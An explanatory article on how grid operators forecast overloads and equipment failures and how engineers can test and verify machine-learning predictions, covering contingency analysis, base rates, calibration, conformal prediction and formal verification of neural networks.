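# Human Oversight and Verification of AI Predictions in Electricity Grids

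## How grid operators predict overloads and failures, and where AI enters

Human oversight and verification of AI predictions in electricity grids covers the tests a forecasting model should pass before anyone relies on it, and the checks people should make before acting on a particular forecast. The forecasts cover customers' demand for electricity, the flows that lines and transformers will have to carry, and the equipment likely to break down. Grid companies have predicted all of these for decades with physics, statistics and experience. They now use machine learning for part of this work, in which software fits a model to past data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Machine learning has advanced much further for some of these forecasts than for others.

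### Who runs a transmission grid

A transmission grid is the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations to local distribution networks and large customers. In North America, several kinds of organisation run it under mandatory standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). About 180 transmission companies switch the lines and transformers and set the equipment's operating limits. Balancing authorities match generation to demand. Eighteen reliability coordinators oversee them and can give the companies orders. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, explain that the coordinators exist because one company's actions can cause problems in a neighbour's area, and only the coordinator sees the whole region. In the European Union, each transmission company is responsible for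 the security of its own area.

On its own, *operator* means the certified person in the control room who may order changes to the grid; the company is the grid operator or utility. NERC certifies operators in North America by examination. In Europe, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires certification for everyone in real-time operation, which the transmission company itself grants. American operators seldom come from engineering departments. Most have worked on line or substation crews, or have run reactors and power plants aboard naval vessels. Anderson and colleagues write that they are sceptical of new technology and insist that tools always be accurate and available.

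### Why overloads matter

An overload occurs when the power flowing through a line or transformer exceeds its rated limit. Current heats the metal it flows through. A hot line lengthens and sags, and if it comes too close to a tree, current can flow through the tree to the ground. Protective relays then detect the fault and automatically open circuit breakers to disconnect, or "trip", the line. In a transformer, the insulation around the windings is most vulnerable to heat, and it deteriorates disproportionately fast as the temperature rises. If necessary, operators will cut off customers to keep a transformer from exceeding 90 to 100 per cent of its thermal rating.

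When a line trips, its power shifts at once to the remaining paths. Some of these may then overload and trip too, which pushes still more power onto the rest. This is called a cascade. A cascade that began when three lines touched trees caused the August 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America.

Hot weather makes overloads more likely because air conditioning increases demand while the heat reduces how much power a line can safely carry. Predicting overloads therefore requires accurate estimates of both the power flowing through a line and the line's limit.

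A cascade can run faster than people can respond, so grid operators try to keep the grid able to survive the next failure. A contingency is the sudden loss of grid equipment such as a line, transformer or generator. The N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single piece of equipment on a contingency list. The European Commission bases its legal definitions of the grid's condition on this rule. In the *normal state*, every flow and voltage is within limits and would remain so after any listed contingency, once the available remedies have taken effect. In the *alert state*, everything is still within limits, but at least one listed contingency would put the grid outside them even after the available remedies were used. In the *emergency state*, a limit has already been broken.

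Choosing which contingencies go on the list requires judgement. Anderson and colleagues report that North American practice covers equipment above 99 kilovolts, generators of at least 50 megawatts (MW), and pairs that could plausibly fail together, such as two lines on the same towers. For a large territory like the western United States, the list can include more than 9,000 contingencies.

### The chain of checks in a control room

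Instruments in substations report flows, voltages and switch positions to the control room every few seconds. Even a small or mid-sized company receives thousands of readings. Some are wrong, and some places have no working instrument.

A state estimator is software that works out the present condition of the grid from these incomplete and noisy measurements. It can do this because accurate readings must agree with one another. Suppose two lines feed a substation and their meters read 48 and 47 MW, while the meter on the only line out reads 99 MW. Power in must equal power out (ignoring small losses), so at least one meter is wrong. The estimator looks for the values that obey the physics and have the smallest sum of squared differences from the readings, giving less weight to meters that engineers trust less. If it trusts all three equally, it adds 1.33 MW to each inflow and subtracts 1.33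 MW from the outflow, which gives 97.67 MW on both sides. Experienced operators do a rough version of this in their heads when they scan a display to check whether the flow into a substation matches the flow out.

Contingency analysis comes next: a computer calculation of the flows and voltages that would follow each listed contingency. The software starts from the state estimator's result, removes one item, solves for the new flows, compares them with the limits, restores the item and goes on to the next. A full solution uses the equations for alternating current and reaches the answer by repeated approximation. A quicker method uses factors worked out in advance. If *d* is the share of a lost line's flow that moves to a second line, then

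flow on the second line afterwards = its flow before + *d* × the lost line's flow.

Anderson and colleagues give an example from a training simulator. One of three lines between two substations is already out of service, and the other two each carry about 70 per cent of their limit. An operator would reason that losing either line would put 70 + 70 = 140 per cent on the other. The computer calculates 134.8 per cent, because some of the power takes other routes, making *d* roughly 0.93 rather than 1. The mental estimate is good enough here to warn of an overload, but it might not be in an unusual grid configuration, where *d* is hard to guess.

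NERC's standards call for an assessment of this kind every 30 minutes. Most utilities run one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if the software cannot find a solution. The European Commission requires contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. In the scheme that Anderson and colleagues describe, the software labels a contingency "harmful" if it would push equipment above 100 per cent of its rating or voltages outside their limits, and "potentially harmful" if equipment would reach 95 per cent of its rating. A contingency for which the equations have no solution gets special attention because the cause may be a model error or a real voltage collapse. The operator usually telephones an engineer to find out which.

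Even the established calculation has limits. It compares one steady condition with another and assumes that the grid passes safely between them, although the loss of a large generator can set off swings that break the system apart. It generally does not follow a cascade either, so equipment that would trip after the first loss stays in the calculation. The results also depend on the model of the grid. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) points out that errors in the model produce both false alarms, in which the software predicts an overload that would not have happened, and missed events, in which it fails to predict a real one. The paper regards missed events as worse.

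The results reach the operator as alarms and lists. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, many with a common cause, and because the applications mostly raise them independently, the operator has to work out what happened. Anderson and colleagues found that operators usually recognise a pattern from earlier events, think of one action that ought to work, and test it mentally or in a simulation. They move to another only if the first falls short, whereas an engineer might lay out several options and compare them. Operators start with actions that cost nothing, such as switching a line or a voltage-control device, then turn to redispatch, which means changing the output of generators at some expense. The last resort is load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers. The operator also tests the plan against the other contingencies on the list before submitting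 it to the reliability coordinator for approval.

Grid operators already cut power to customers on the basis of calculations. In June 2022, after a windstorm brought down dozens of lines in Ohio, the transmission company and its reliability coordinator ran a contingency analysis for five simultaneous losses. They then called for 500 MW of load shedding to prevent a cascade that had not yet begun.

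### How a small forecast error hides a breach

Real-time contingency analysis starts from measurements, but engineers running the same calculation for the following day must start from a forecast of demand.

In a simple example, two equal parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, together supply a town. The forecast for tomorrow evening is 95 MW, so each line should carry 47.5 MW. If one fails, the other carries all 95 MW and stays within its rating, so the plan satisfies the N-1 rule.

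If demand is 8 per cent above forecast, the total is 95 × 1.08 = 102.6 MW. Each line carries 51.3 MW, about half its rating, so the meter readings look normal. But if either line failed, the other would have to carry all 102.6 MW, which is above its 100 MW rating. The grid breaches the N-1 rule once demand passes 100 MW, which takes a forecast error of only 5.3 per cent.

A real-time run would find the breach within minutes because it would start from the measured 51.3 MW, but by then the operator has fewer ways to deal with it. A day earlier, the utility could have arranged for a generator in the town to be running. A generator that needs six hours to start can't help if the breach is found at six in the evening. The European definitions of grid states also depend on which remedies are available in time. The grid is still in its normal state if a remedy available at that moment would bring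 the flow back under 100 MW after the loss. Otherwise it is in the alert state, and because of the forecast, nobody noticed it getting there.

The 95 per cent threshold offers some protection. The forecast figures class the loss of one line as "potentially harmful", so a careful planner would have checked this case more closely. If the forecast had been 94 MW, the label would not have appeared, but the same 8 per cent error would still have caused an overload, at 101.5 MW.

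### Three kinds of prediction

The established way to forecast demand and renewable output hours to days ahead is statistical. Forecasters relate past demand to temperature, the hour and the day of the week, then add the weather forecast. For wind and solar power, they use predicted wind speed and sunshine. Simple versions fit straight-line relationships, which work poorly on a grid with many batteries, rooftop panels and customers who respond to prices. Machine-learning models can fit more complicated patterns, and they are in regular use for these forecasts. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two such tools at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, the grid operator for about 90 per cent of the state's demand. One predicts how much energy is stored in batteries, and the other predicts how much power large flexible consumers will draw. Both forecast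 two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Their main forecast is the average of seven models of different types, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces errors that differ from model to model, but not an error that all seven have learned from the same data.

A forecast that is too high costs money because generators stand ready for demand that never comes. A forecast that is too low can leave the grid short of generation or line capacity, as in the example of the town. These errors are not equally harmful, and a model that is right on average may still be wrong on the few days when accuracy matters most. ERCOT lists as a possible use of machine learning a model that learns which weather patterns tend to precede large forecast errors and warns operators when to distrust the forecast.

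**Overloads after a contingency, minutes to a day ahead.** The established method is the physics calculation already described, and the main argument for machine learning is speed. ERCOT, for instance, limits the range of its real-time studies because one of its optimisation programs takes too long to run. Researchers have proposed using learned models to choose which contingencies need a full calculation, rank them by severity, or estimate the resulting flows directly. The idea goes back to the 1970s, but Anderson and colleagues concluded in August 2024 that "few (if any)" of these tools had reached utility control rooms. They say the obstacle is that the grid's layout keeps changing as equipment goes in and out of service, so a model must work on layouts unlike those in its training data. This mismatch between training and use is called distribution shift. A physics calculation still works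 on a new layout, provided that someone has entered it correctly.

The consequences of a learned model's errors depend on how the model is used. If it only selects contingencies for full calculation, a false alarm wastes a little computing time. A missed event is far more serious, because the contingency is never fully calculated and the control room has no reason to look for it. Cassiadoro and colleagues suggest a safer arrangement, in which a learned model runs beside the conventional analysis and estimates how likely each predicted violation is to be genuine. The physics-based analysis still covers every contingency on the list, but the operator may dismiss a true warning because the model rated it improbable. In either arrangement, a missed overload can end in a cascade, while acting on a false alarm leads to needless redispatch or, at worst, needless power cuts.

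**Equipment failure, weeks to years ahead.** Utilities have long relied on inspections at fixed intervals, the age and history of each item, and measurements of its condition. A transformer's temperature gauge, for example, has a second needle that marks the highest temperature since it was last reset. Laboratories also test transformer oil for gases that form when something inside is overheating or sparking. Machine learning can combine many such signs. Two common techniques are logistic regression, which turns the signs into a probability that the item will soon fail, and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The appeal is clear in a country where, according to Cassiadoro and colleagues, about 70 per cent of transmission lines and power transformers are at least 25 years old.

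Contingency analysis works out what would happen if a transformer were lost, regardless of how likely that is, while a failure model predicts whether it will be lost. If the model misses a failure, the transformer breaks down in service, possibly damaging whatever is nearby, and a replacement takes a long time to arrive. A false alarm wastes a crew's visit, and if the crew has to take healthy equipment out of service to examine it, the grid is weaker until the work is finished. For example, if operators switch off one of a town's two lines for a repair it did not need, a single fault on the other line leaves the town without any supply from the grid.

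### Who acts, and how much time there is

The harm a wrong prediction does also depends on how the prediction leads to action on the grid. A decision-support tool informs or recommends, while a person decides and acts. Contingency analysis is the standard example. It displays the harmful contingencies, and the operator decides how to respond and gives the orders.

With a human in the loop, the software takes no action until a person approves it. For example, a program might find a way to relieve an overloaded line by reconfiguring a substation, prepare the switching commands, and hold them until the operator approves. Cassiadoro and colleagues think tools to find such reconfigurations would be valuable, because operators rarely have these tools and so seldom reconfigure substations to relieve overloads.

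With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Automatic generation control, which continually adjusts the output of power stations to keep the grid's frequency steady, has worked this way for decades without machine learning. Protective relays operate without human involvement because they have to clear a fault in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for useful human review.

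Human approval of a prediction is only as useful as the checks the person can make first. When a model predicts that a transformer will fail within months, an engineer can order a second oil sample, compare the unit with others of the same design, and ask the manufacturer. If the answers conflict, there is usually time to wait for another reading. In an emergency, the equipment and the rules limit the time available. Operators have 15 minutes to bring the grid back within its most critical limits, those whose breach could lead to uncontrolled separation or a cascade. That is long enough for three runs of a five-minute contingency analysis. In the same 15 minutes, the operator must notice the problem among the alarms, decide whether it is real, telephone other control rooms, and carry out the remedy, which for some equipment means sending a crew by truck.

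To prepare for emergencies, utility engineers study the most dangerous contingencies offline and turn the results into written procedures that operators can carry out quickly. A machine-learning tool that recommends emergency actions would need at least as much preparation, because an operator with only a few minutes left can reject an implausible recommendation but has little time to test a plausible one.

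## What mathematics can establish about a forecast's reliability

When there is no time to test a recommendation, the operator depends on what engineers established about the model beforehand. Engineers can establish some of this by calculation alone. They can work out how a model's error rates affect the share of its alarms that will be right, and how many real events a test must include to support a claim of a low miss rate. Statisticians can put an interval around a forecast that will contain the actual value at a guaranteed rate, and computer scientists can prove limits on a neural network's output. Each result depends on assumptions, several of which do not hold in a power grid.

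### Why most failure alarms are false

Suppose a utility owns 10,000 transformers and 50 of them fail in a year. A model flags 80 per cent of those 50 in advance, but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,950 healthy ones. It raises 40 true alarms and about 498 false ones, so only about 7 per cent of its roughly 538 alarms are correct.

The reason is the base rate, which is how often the predicted event occurs in the whole population. Healthy transformers outnumber failing ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the failures do. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of failures the model flags and *f* the share of healthy units it flags, then

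share of alarms that are right = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

With a low base rate, cutting false alarms improves this share far more than catching extra failures does. If the model flagged all 50 failures, the share would rise only from 7 to 9 per cent. If it caught no extra failures but flagged 0.5 per cent of healthy transformers instead of 5 per cent, the share would reach 45 per cent. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical tests, considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. For an otherwise perfect test, a false-positive rate of one in 13,000 lowers the share of positive results that are correct from 100 to 4.9 per cent. If the test also misses a tenth of the real cases, the share falls only to 4.5 per cent.

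Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the model's usefulness. A program that never flags anything classifies 99.5 per cent of the transformers correctly, while the model in the example classifies only 95 per cent correctly. The model's alarms are still useful, because a flagged transformer is about 15 times as likely to fail as the average one. Only about one in 950 unflagged transformers fails.

### When an alarm justifies action

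Whether a 7 per cent chance of failure calls for action depends on the cost of the action. Let *p* be the probability that the failure will happen if nobody acts, *C* the cost of acting, and *L* the loss that acting would avoid if the failure really was on its way. Doing nothing carries an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Acting costs *C* whether the alarm was true or false. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when

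*p* > *C* / *L*.

In an invented example for the same fleet, a failure in service costs $1 million more than a planned replacement. Sending a crew to take an oil sample costs $5,000. The sample reveals 80 per cent of coming failures in time, so it saves an average of $800,000 when a failure is coming. Leaving aside the cost of follow-up work, the threshold probability of failure is 5,000 / 800,000, or about 0.6 per cent. A flagged transformer's probability of 7 per cent is well above that threshold, but the average transformer's 0.5 per cent is just below it, so sampling the whole fleet would cost more than it saved.

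Disconnecting the transformer for an internal examination has a higher threshold. Suppose it costs $200,000, mostly because more expensive power stations have to run while the unit is out, and avoids the full $1 million. The threshold is then 20 per cent, and the alarm alone does not justify disconnection. This is 32 times the threshold for an inspection, even though the transformer and the forecast are the same. A utility that sets a single alarm level for both decisions will either inspect too rarely or disconnect too often.

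A cheap oil test can also provide the evidence for an expensive disconnection. If the test gives an abnormal result for 80 per cent of transformers that will fail and 5 per cent of healthy ones, then the flagged units with abnormal results will include 32 that will fail and about 25 that will not. The probability of failure after an abnormal result is therefore 56 per cent, which is high enough to justify disconnection. After a normal result it is 1.7 per cent, which is too low to justify disconnection but high enough to make another test worthwhile.

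This second step assumes that the oil test and the model make their mistakes independently. If the model already used gas readings from the same oil, the healthy transformers it wrongly flagged will often be the ones with unusual gas readings, and the oil test will wrongly flag them too. An engineer should therefore check the model against a measurement it did not have.

The costs in the formula are hard to estimate. The cost of disconnection includes the small risk that another fault will cut off customers while the grid is weaker. If estimates of the loss from a blackout differ tenfold, so does the threshold. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, warn that in high-stakes settings "expected performance is a weak guide" because rare conditions can account for most of the harm. The rule can take rare disasters into account only if someone supplies their probability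 and cost, which are usually the figures with the least data behind them.

### How many real events a test needs

The 80 per cent catch rate in the example was an assumption. A utility has to estimate the real rate from actual failures, and it needs a surprisingly large number of them to show that its miss rate is low.

Let *r* be the model's true miss rate. If the events are independent, the chance that the model gets through *n* of them without a miss is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A perfect test result rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, every miss rate that would make such a result less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline rate satisfies (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so

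upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 / *n*.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a miss rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 real events with no misses. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who reported a series of more than 30 patients without a death or complication. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the requirement rises to about 460 events. A single miss raises the requirement at 95 per cent confidence to about 470.

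Only failures count towards this total, because uneventful days provide evidence about false alarms but not about misses. The illustrative utility, with 50 failures a year, would need six years without a miss. Its engineers would probably retrain the model at least once in that time, and the earlier results would then belong to a different model. Even the 80 per cent figure would be uncertain after one year, because catching 40 of 50 failures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 66 to 90 per cent. The same year provides data on 9,950 healthy transformers, so the engineers can soon estimate the false-alarm rate quite precisely.

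Overloads are even rarer, because the N-1 rule exists to prevent them. When an operator redispatches generation after a warning and no overload follows, the record doesn't show whether the warning was correct. Engineers can recalculate what would have happened without the redispatch, or simulate thousands of overloads, but both tests depend on their model of the grid. If a forecasting system misses none of 300 simulated overloads, that result limits its likely miss rate in the simulator, but not necessarily on the real grid.

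Events on a grid also arrive together. Suppose a utility has collected 300 overloads, but they come from ten heatwaves with 30 overloads each. If the model handled one overload in a heatwave correctly, it probably handled the others too, because the weather and the errors in the weather forecast were much the same. Survey statisticians use a correction for this kind of clustering:

effective number of events = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*),

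where *k* is the number of events in each cluster and *c* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 overloads are worth about 19 independent ones, and a perfect record shows only that the miss rate is below about 14 per cent. If the events within a heatwave were perfectly correlated, there would be just ten, and the limit would be 26 per cent. The correction is rough, but engineers can apply the idea by counting storms and heatwaves as well as overloads.

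Testing is impractical for demonstrating very low failure rates. Showing a miss rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 independent events. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini looked back after 20 years on their work on such claims for computer systems. They had examined evidence including testing, models of how reliability grows as engineers fix faults, and redundant parts. Each kind of evidence ran into limits as the required reliability rose.

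Using the 3/*n* limit in the rule for acting on alarms can also be a mistake. After 60 events without a miss, the limit is 5 per cent, but that is the highest miss rate reasonably consistent with the data, and the true rate is probably lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that such deliberately conservative limits may distort later decision calculations. A new tool with few tests would look worse than an old one with many, even if the new tool had missed nothing. The paper argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and recommends starting from everything already known about the likely rate, updating that with the test results, and carrying the whole range of uncertainty into the decision.

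### Calibration

The rule for acting on an alarm also requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 10 per cent of the transformers to which it gives a 10 per cent chance of failure should fail. Suppose the model in the example gave a 30 per cent chance of failure with every alarm, although only 7 per cent of the alarms were right. Using the 20 per cent threshold, the utility would disconnect all 538 flagged transformers, 498 of them healthy.

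To check calibration, engineers group past predictions by stated probability and count the events in each group. The groups must be large when the stated probability is small. Among 100 transformers with a stated 2 per cent chance of failure, the expected number of failures is two, but there is a 13 per cent chance of seeing none even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If 0.5 per cent of the transformers in a fleet fail, a model that gives every transformer a 0.5 per cent chance is also perfectly calibrated, but it does not help engineers decide where to send a crew.

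### Conformal prediction

Demand forecasts predict a quantity, so the natural statement of uncertainty is an interval: tomorrow's peak will be between 89 and 101 MW, with 90 per cent probability. An interval's coverage is how often the actual value falls inside it. Many forecasting models produce intervals whose real coverage is lower than the stated figure. Conformal prediction corrects this by setting the width from the model's own past errors. In its simplest form, engineers take four steps:

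1. Fit the forecasting model to one block of past days.
2. Run it on *m* other days that it has not seen, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number *k*, where *k* is (*m* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up, and *α* is the share of misses they will accept.
4. Issue tomorrow's forecast plus and minus that error.

The guarantee is

probability that the actual value lies in the interval ≥ 1 − *α*.

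The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the *m* calibration days and the new day is equally likely. The new day's error is then equally likely to take any of the *m* + 1 ranks. The chance that it is among the *k* smallest is at least *k* / (*m* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α*. This holds even if the forecasting model is bad, but the intervals will then be wide.

With 99 calibration days and 90 per cent coverage, *k* is 90. In the earlier example of the town that depends on two 100 MW lines, if the forecast is 95 MW and the 90th smallest error was 6 MW, the interval runs from 89 to 101 MW. The upper end exceeds 100 MW, the level above which losing one line would overload the other, so the planner has a reason to schedule the local generator.

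Days on a grid are not exchangeable, because one day's forecast error tends to resemble the previous day's. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, prove that coverage still approaches the target as the blocks of data grow, even for many series whose errors stay correlated over long periods. Their proof assumes that the statistical behaviour of the series does not change over time and that the fitted model becomes accurate as it gets more data.

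They also tried the method on the New York grid operator's day-ahead demand forecasts. After fixing the design on data from 2005 to 2013, they applied it once to 111,010 hourly forecasts from January 2014 to August 2026. With two years of calibration days, the 90 per cent intervals contained the actual demand 89.5 per cent of the time. The intervals were 1,017 MW wide on average, or 5.8 per cent of the forecast. Yearly coverage ranged from 93.4 per cent in 2019 down to 83.3 per cent in 2016, when demand fell outside the interval in one hour out of six rather than the expected one in ten.

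### How average coverage hides failures on peak days

The conformal guarantee applies to average coverage over all days. Suppose a year has 15 days of extreme demand and 350 ordinary ones. If the forecast intervals cover the outcome on 326 of the ordinary days but only 3 of the extreme ones, they cover 329 days out of 365, or 90.1 per cent. They meet a 90 per cent target despite failing on 12 of the 15 days when the grid is closest to its limits.

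The shortage of extreme days also limits the obvious remedy, which is to calibrate them separately. With 15 days and a 90 per cent target, *k* is 16 × 0.9, rounded up to 15, so the largest of the 15 errors sets the width. With a 95 per cent target, *k* would be 16, but there are only 15 errors. That target requires at least 19 extreme days.

Another option is to give more weight to past cases that resemble the present one. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for forecasts of renewable generation and checks the coverage hour by hour. The standard methods missed the target coverage substantially in the early morning and evening. The weighted method stayed close to it at all hours by widening the intervals at those times and often narrowing them around midday. This works for the hour of the day because every day supplies another example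 of each hour, but few past cases resemble a once-in-a-decade heatwave.

Misses can also come in runs. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compares six methods on 2,000 half-hourly readings of electricity demand in New South Wales. Their average coverage was similar, between 92.7 and 95 per cent, but their longest runs of misses ranged from one to seven. A run of seven means demand was outside the interval for three and a half hours, long enough for an operator to run out of slow remedies. One method's intervals had an infinite average width, so at least one of them ruled out no level of demand. Anyone assessing such a tool should ask for the interval widths and the longest run of misses as well as the average coverage.

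### What distribution shift does to the guarantee

Distribution shift, the mismatch between training and use, breaks exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the simplest form, in which coverage falls below the target because difficult cases are more common in use than in the calibration data. A summer with more extreme days than the calibration years would have this effect even if the model handled each kind of day as before.

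If engineers know how the mix has changed, they can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) sets out the standard method, which weights each calibration case by

*w*(*x*) = how common conditions *x* are in use / how common they were in the calibration data.

If extreme days make up 4 per cent of the calibration data and 20 per cent of the coming summer, each extreme day gets a weight of 5 and each ordinary day about 0.83. The guarantee then holds again if the weights are right and demand still responds to the weather in the same way. The second condition fails if customers have since bought air conditioners or batteries, which change demand at 35 degrees. Weighting also does not help with temperatures absent from the calibration data. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to some shifts in which the response itself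 changes, but only within a class of shifts the user specifies in advance.

Adaptive methods need no such forecast of the change, because they widen the intervals after misses and narrow them after successes. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) reports that one of these methods brought coverage in European day-ahead electricity markets back from about 74 per cent to its 80 per cent target. Correcting after a miss is acceptable for a price forecaster, who has a new result every day, but in a control room the first miss of a heatwave may matter most.

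Detecting a shift is easier than judging its effect. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) follows eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1 per cent in some tasks and by more than 70 per cent in others. Standard shift detectors found a shift in all eight, but their readings had almost no correlation with the size of the drop. The sample is small and none of the tasks involved electricity, but the result is a reason to track coverage itself after a detector reports a shift, rather than assume that a low reading means a small drop.

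### Formal verification of neural networks

Testing and conformal prediction draw conclusions from samples. Formal verification instead proves a statement about every input in a chosen range. It can prove, for example, that a network's output never exceeds a limit for any combination of customer loads between 60 and 100 per cent of their nominal values. Such proofs are possible because a trained neural network is a fixed formula. In the most common type, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

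In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) published what they believed was the first such framework for power systems. Their networks classified a state of the grid as safe or unsafe under the N-1 rule. They used a yes-or-no variable to represent whether each unit's sum is positive, which turned the network into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. The software then searches a region around a given state for the point where the network's classification is closest to changing. If the classification is still "safe" at that point, it is "safe" throughout the region.

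They applied this to test grids of up to 162 buses (a bus is a connection point in the grid model, roughly a substation). On the largest grid, they considered the loss of each of 24 critical lines. Exact verification was already slow, and one question about the full neural network was still unanswered after 50 minutes. After they removed 80 per cent of the network's weights and retrained it, the same question took 22 seconds to answer.

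One result on their nine-bus grid shows that a correct proof about a neural network's output does not guarantee that the output is right about the grid. Starting from a lightly loaded state, they computed how far generation and demand could move before the network stopped classifying the grid as safe, and compared this with the point at which the grid actually became unsafe, at 31.7 per cent of the input range. For one of the networks, the region it always classified as safe was slightly larger than the region that really was, so the proof held even though the network classified some unsafe states as safe.

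They defined the correct answers using the simplified "DC" model of power flow, which ignores losses and treats all voltages as equal to their nominal value, so a state that is safe under this model could still have a voltage problem. Later work included more of the physics. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023), for example, took problems that include the grid's equations and rewrote them in a form that general verification software accepts.

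Faster methods are less exact. They start with a range for each input and carry it through the network layer by layer to obtain a range that must contain the output but can be far too wide. Suppose two units each pass on the same demand, somewhere between 60 and 100 MW, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always zero, but a method that treats the two ranges separately gives −40 to 40 MW. Better methods keep track of such connections, or split the input range into smaller pieces and treat each one separately, but they take more computing time.

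In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues applied these methods to grids of 57 to 793 buses, using the full equations for alternating current. Their neural networks imitate optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator outputs that keep flows and voltages within limits. They trained some networks in the ordinary way and others with a penalty for the worst violation that a quick version of the proof could not rule out. They then computed a proven ceiling on violations for any loads between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal. The table gives the results on generators' power limits for the networks that predict generator settings directly. The figures are in "per unit", where one unit is usually 100 MW.

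| Test grid | Largest violation in 5,000 test cases | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 118 buses | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 300 buses | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 793 buses | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |

By the 3/*n* rule, 5,000 test cases without a violation show that fewer than about 0.06 per cent of similar cases would produce one. The ceiling applies to every case in the range, including those that random sampling would almost never find. The worst real violation lies between the two columns, and the gap may reflect rare dangerous inputs, loose bounds, or both. Giraud and colleagues attribute many of the high ceilings to loose bounds and time limits of 100 to 300 seconds.

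They describe their work as the first to verify all the operating constraints of such networks on large grids. They verify each constraint by computing a ceiling on how far the network could violate it, and most of the ceilings are above zero. A second type of network, which predicts the voltage at every bus, allowed them to check line flows as well. They proved that it would cause no line overloads on the 57-bus grid, but could not rule them out on the three larger grids. On the 793-bus grid, the training penalty lowered the ceiling on voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage, which is physically absurd, to 35 per cent of it. They acknowledge that this might still be too high for widespread use.

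As the range of loads narrowed, nearly all the ceilings for the networks that predict generator settings fell close to zero. Engineers could therefore get a stronger proof for the loads they expect tomorrow than for a whole year's loads. The ceilings for the networks that predict voltages stayed high even for very narrow ranges.

### What a proof inherits from the grid model

The networks that Giraud and colleagues verified take only customers' loads as input. The layout of the grid is fixed, with every line in service, so the proofs do not address the N-1 rule. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present verification software for graph neural networks, which take the layout as part of their input and so are better suited to a grid that changes. Their power-flow test used a 24-bus grid and small variations in the power at each bus, and they call the result a feasibility demonstration.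 For some buses, the software could not prove that the voltage would stay within limits.

Proofs can cover grids of realistic size when no neural network is involved. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) applied the range-by-range method to the dispatch problem itself, on a grid of 8,316 buses with 6,289 contingencies. A single period took at most 23.8 seconds on average. The method bounded the best economic result any dispatch could achieve under the simplified DC model. This work suggests that the number of contingencies need not be the obstacle, but it does not show that anyone can verify a neural network on a grid of that size.

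When a full proof is infeasible, Tumlin and colleagues use conformal prediction instead. Their software runs the network on many sampled inputs and estimates a region that contains nearly all its outputs. Covering 99.9 per cent of outputs with 99.9 per cent confidence takes 9,230 samples, which are easy to produce because each requires a run of the network, not a real failure. The guarantee applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the samples, and it allows rare exceptions.

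"Verified" can also describe something weaker. In *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025), a model of power-system stability passes verification when a set of random samples contains no counterexample. This is a test, so the 3/*n* rule applies. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) goes further for railway power supplies by checking stability at points on a fine mesh and adding a safety margin for the gaps, based on how fast the function can change between points. But the maximum rate of change is an estimate. If that estimate is too low, the function could cross the limit between two points that both passed.

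Even a complete proof relies on the line ratings, equipment data and operating limits in the grid model. If someone entered a rating of 120 MW for a line that can carry only 100 MW, the software may correctly prove that the flow will never exceed 120 MW. The neural network's errors can also undermine a proof. The voltage-predicting networks of Giraud and colleagues imply a load at each bus, and on the 793-bus grid those loads matched the real ones only 85 to 90 per cent on average. A proof that the predicted flows stay within limits is therefore partly about loads that differ from the real ones.

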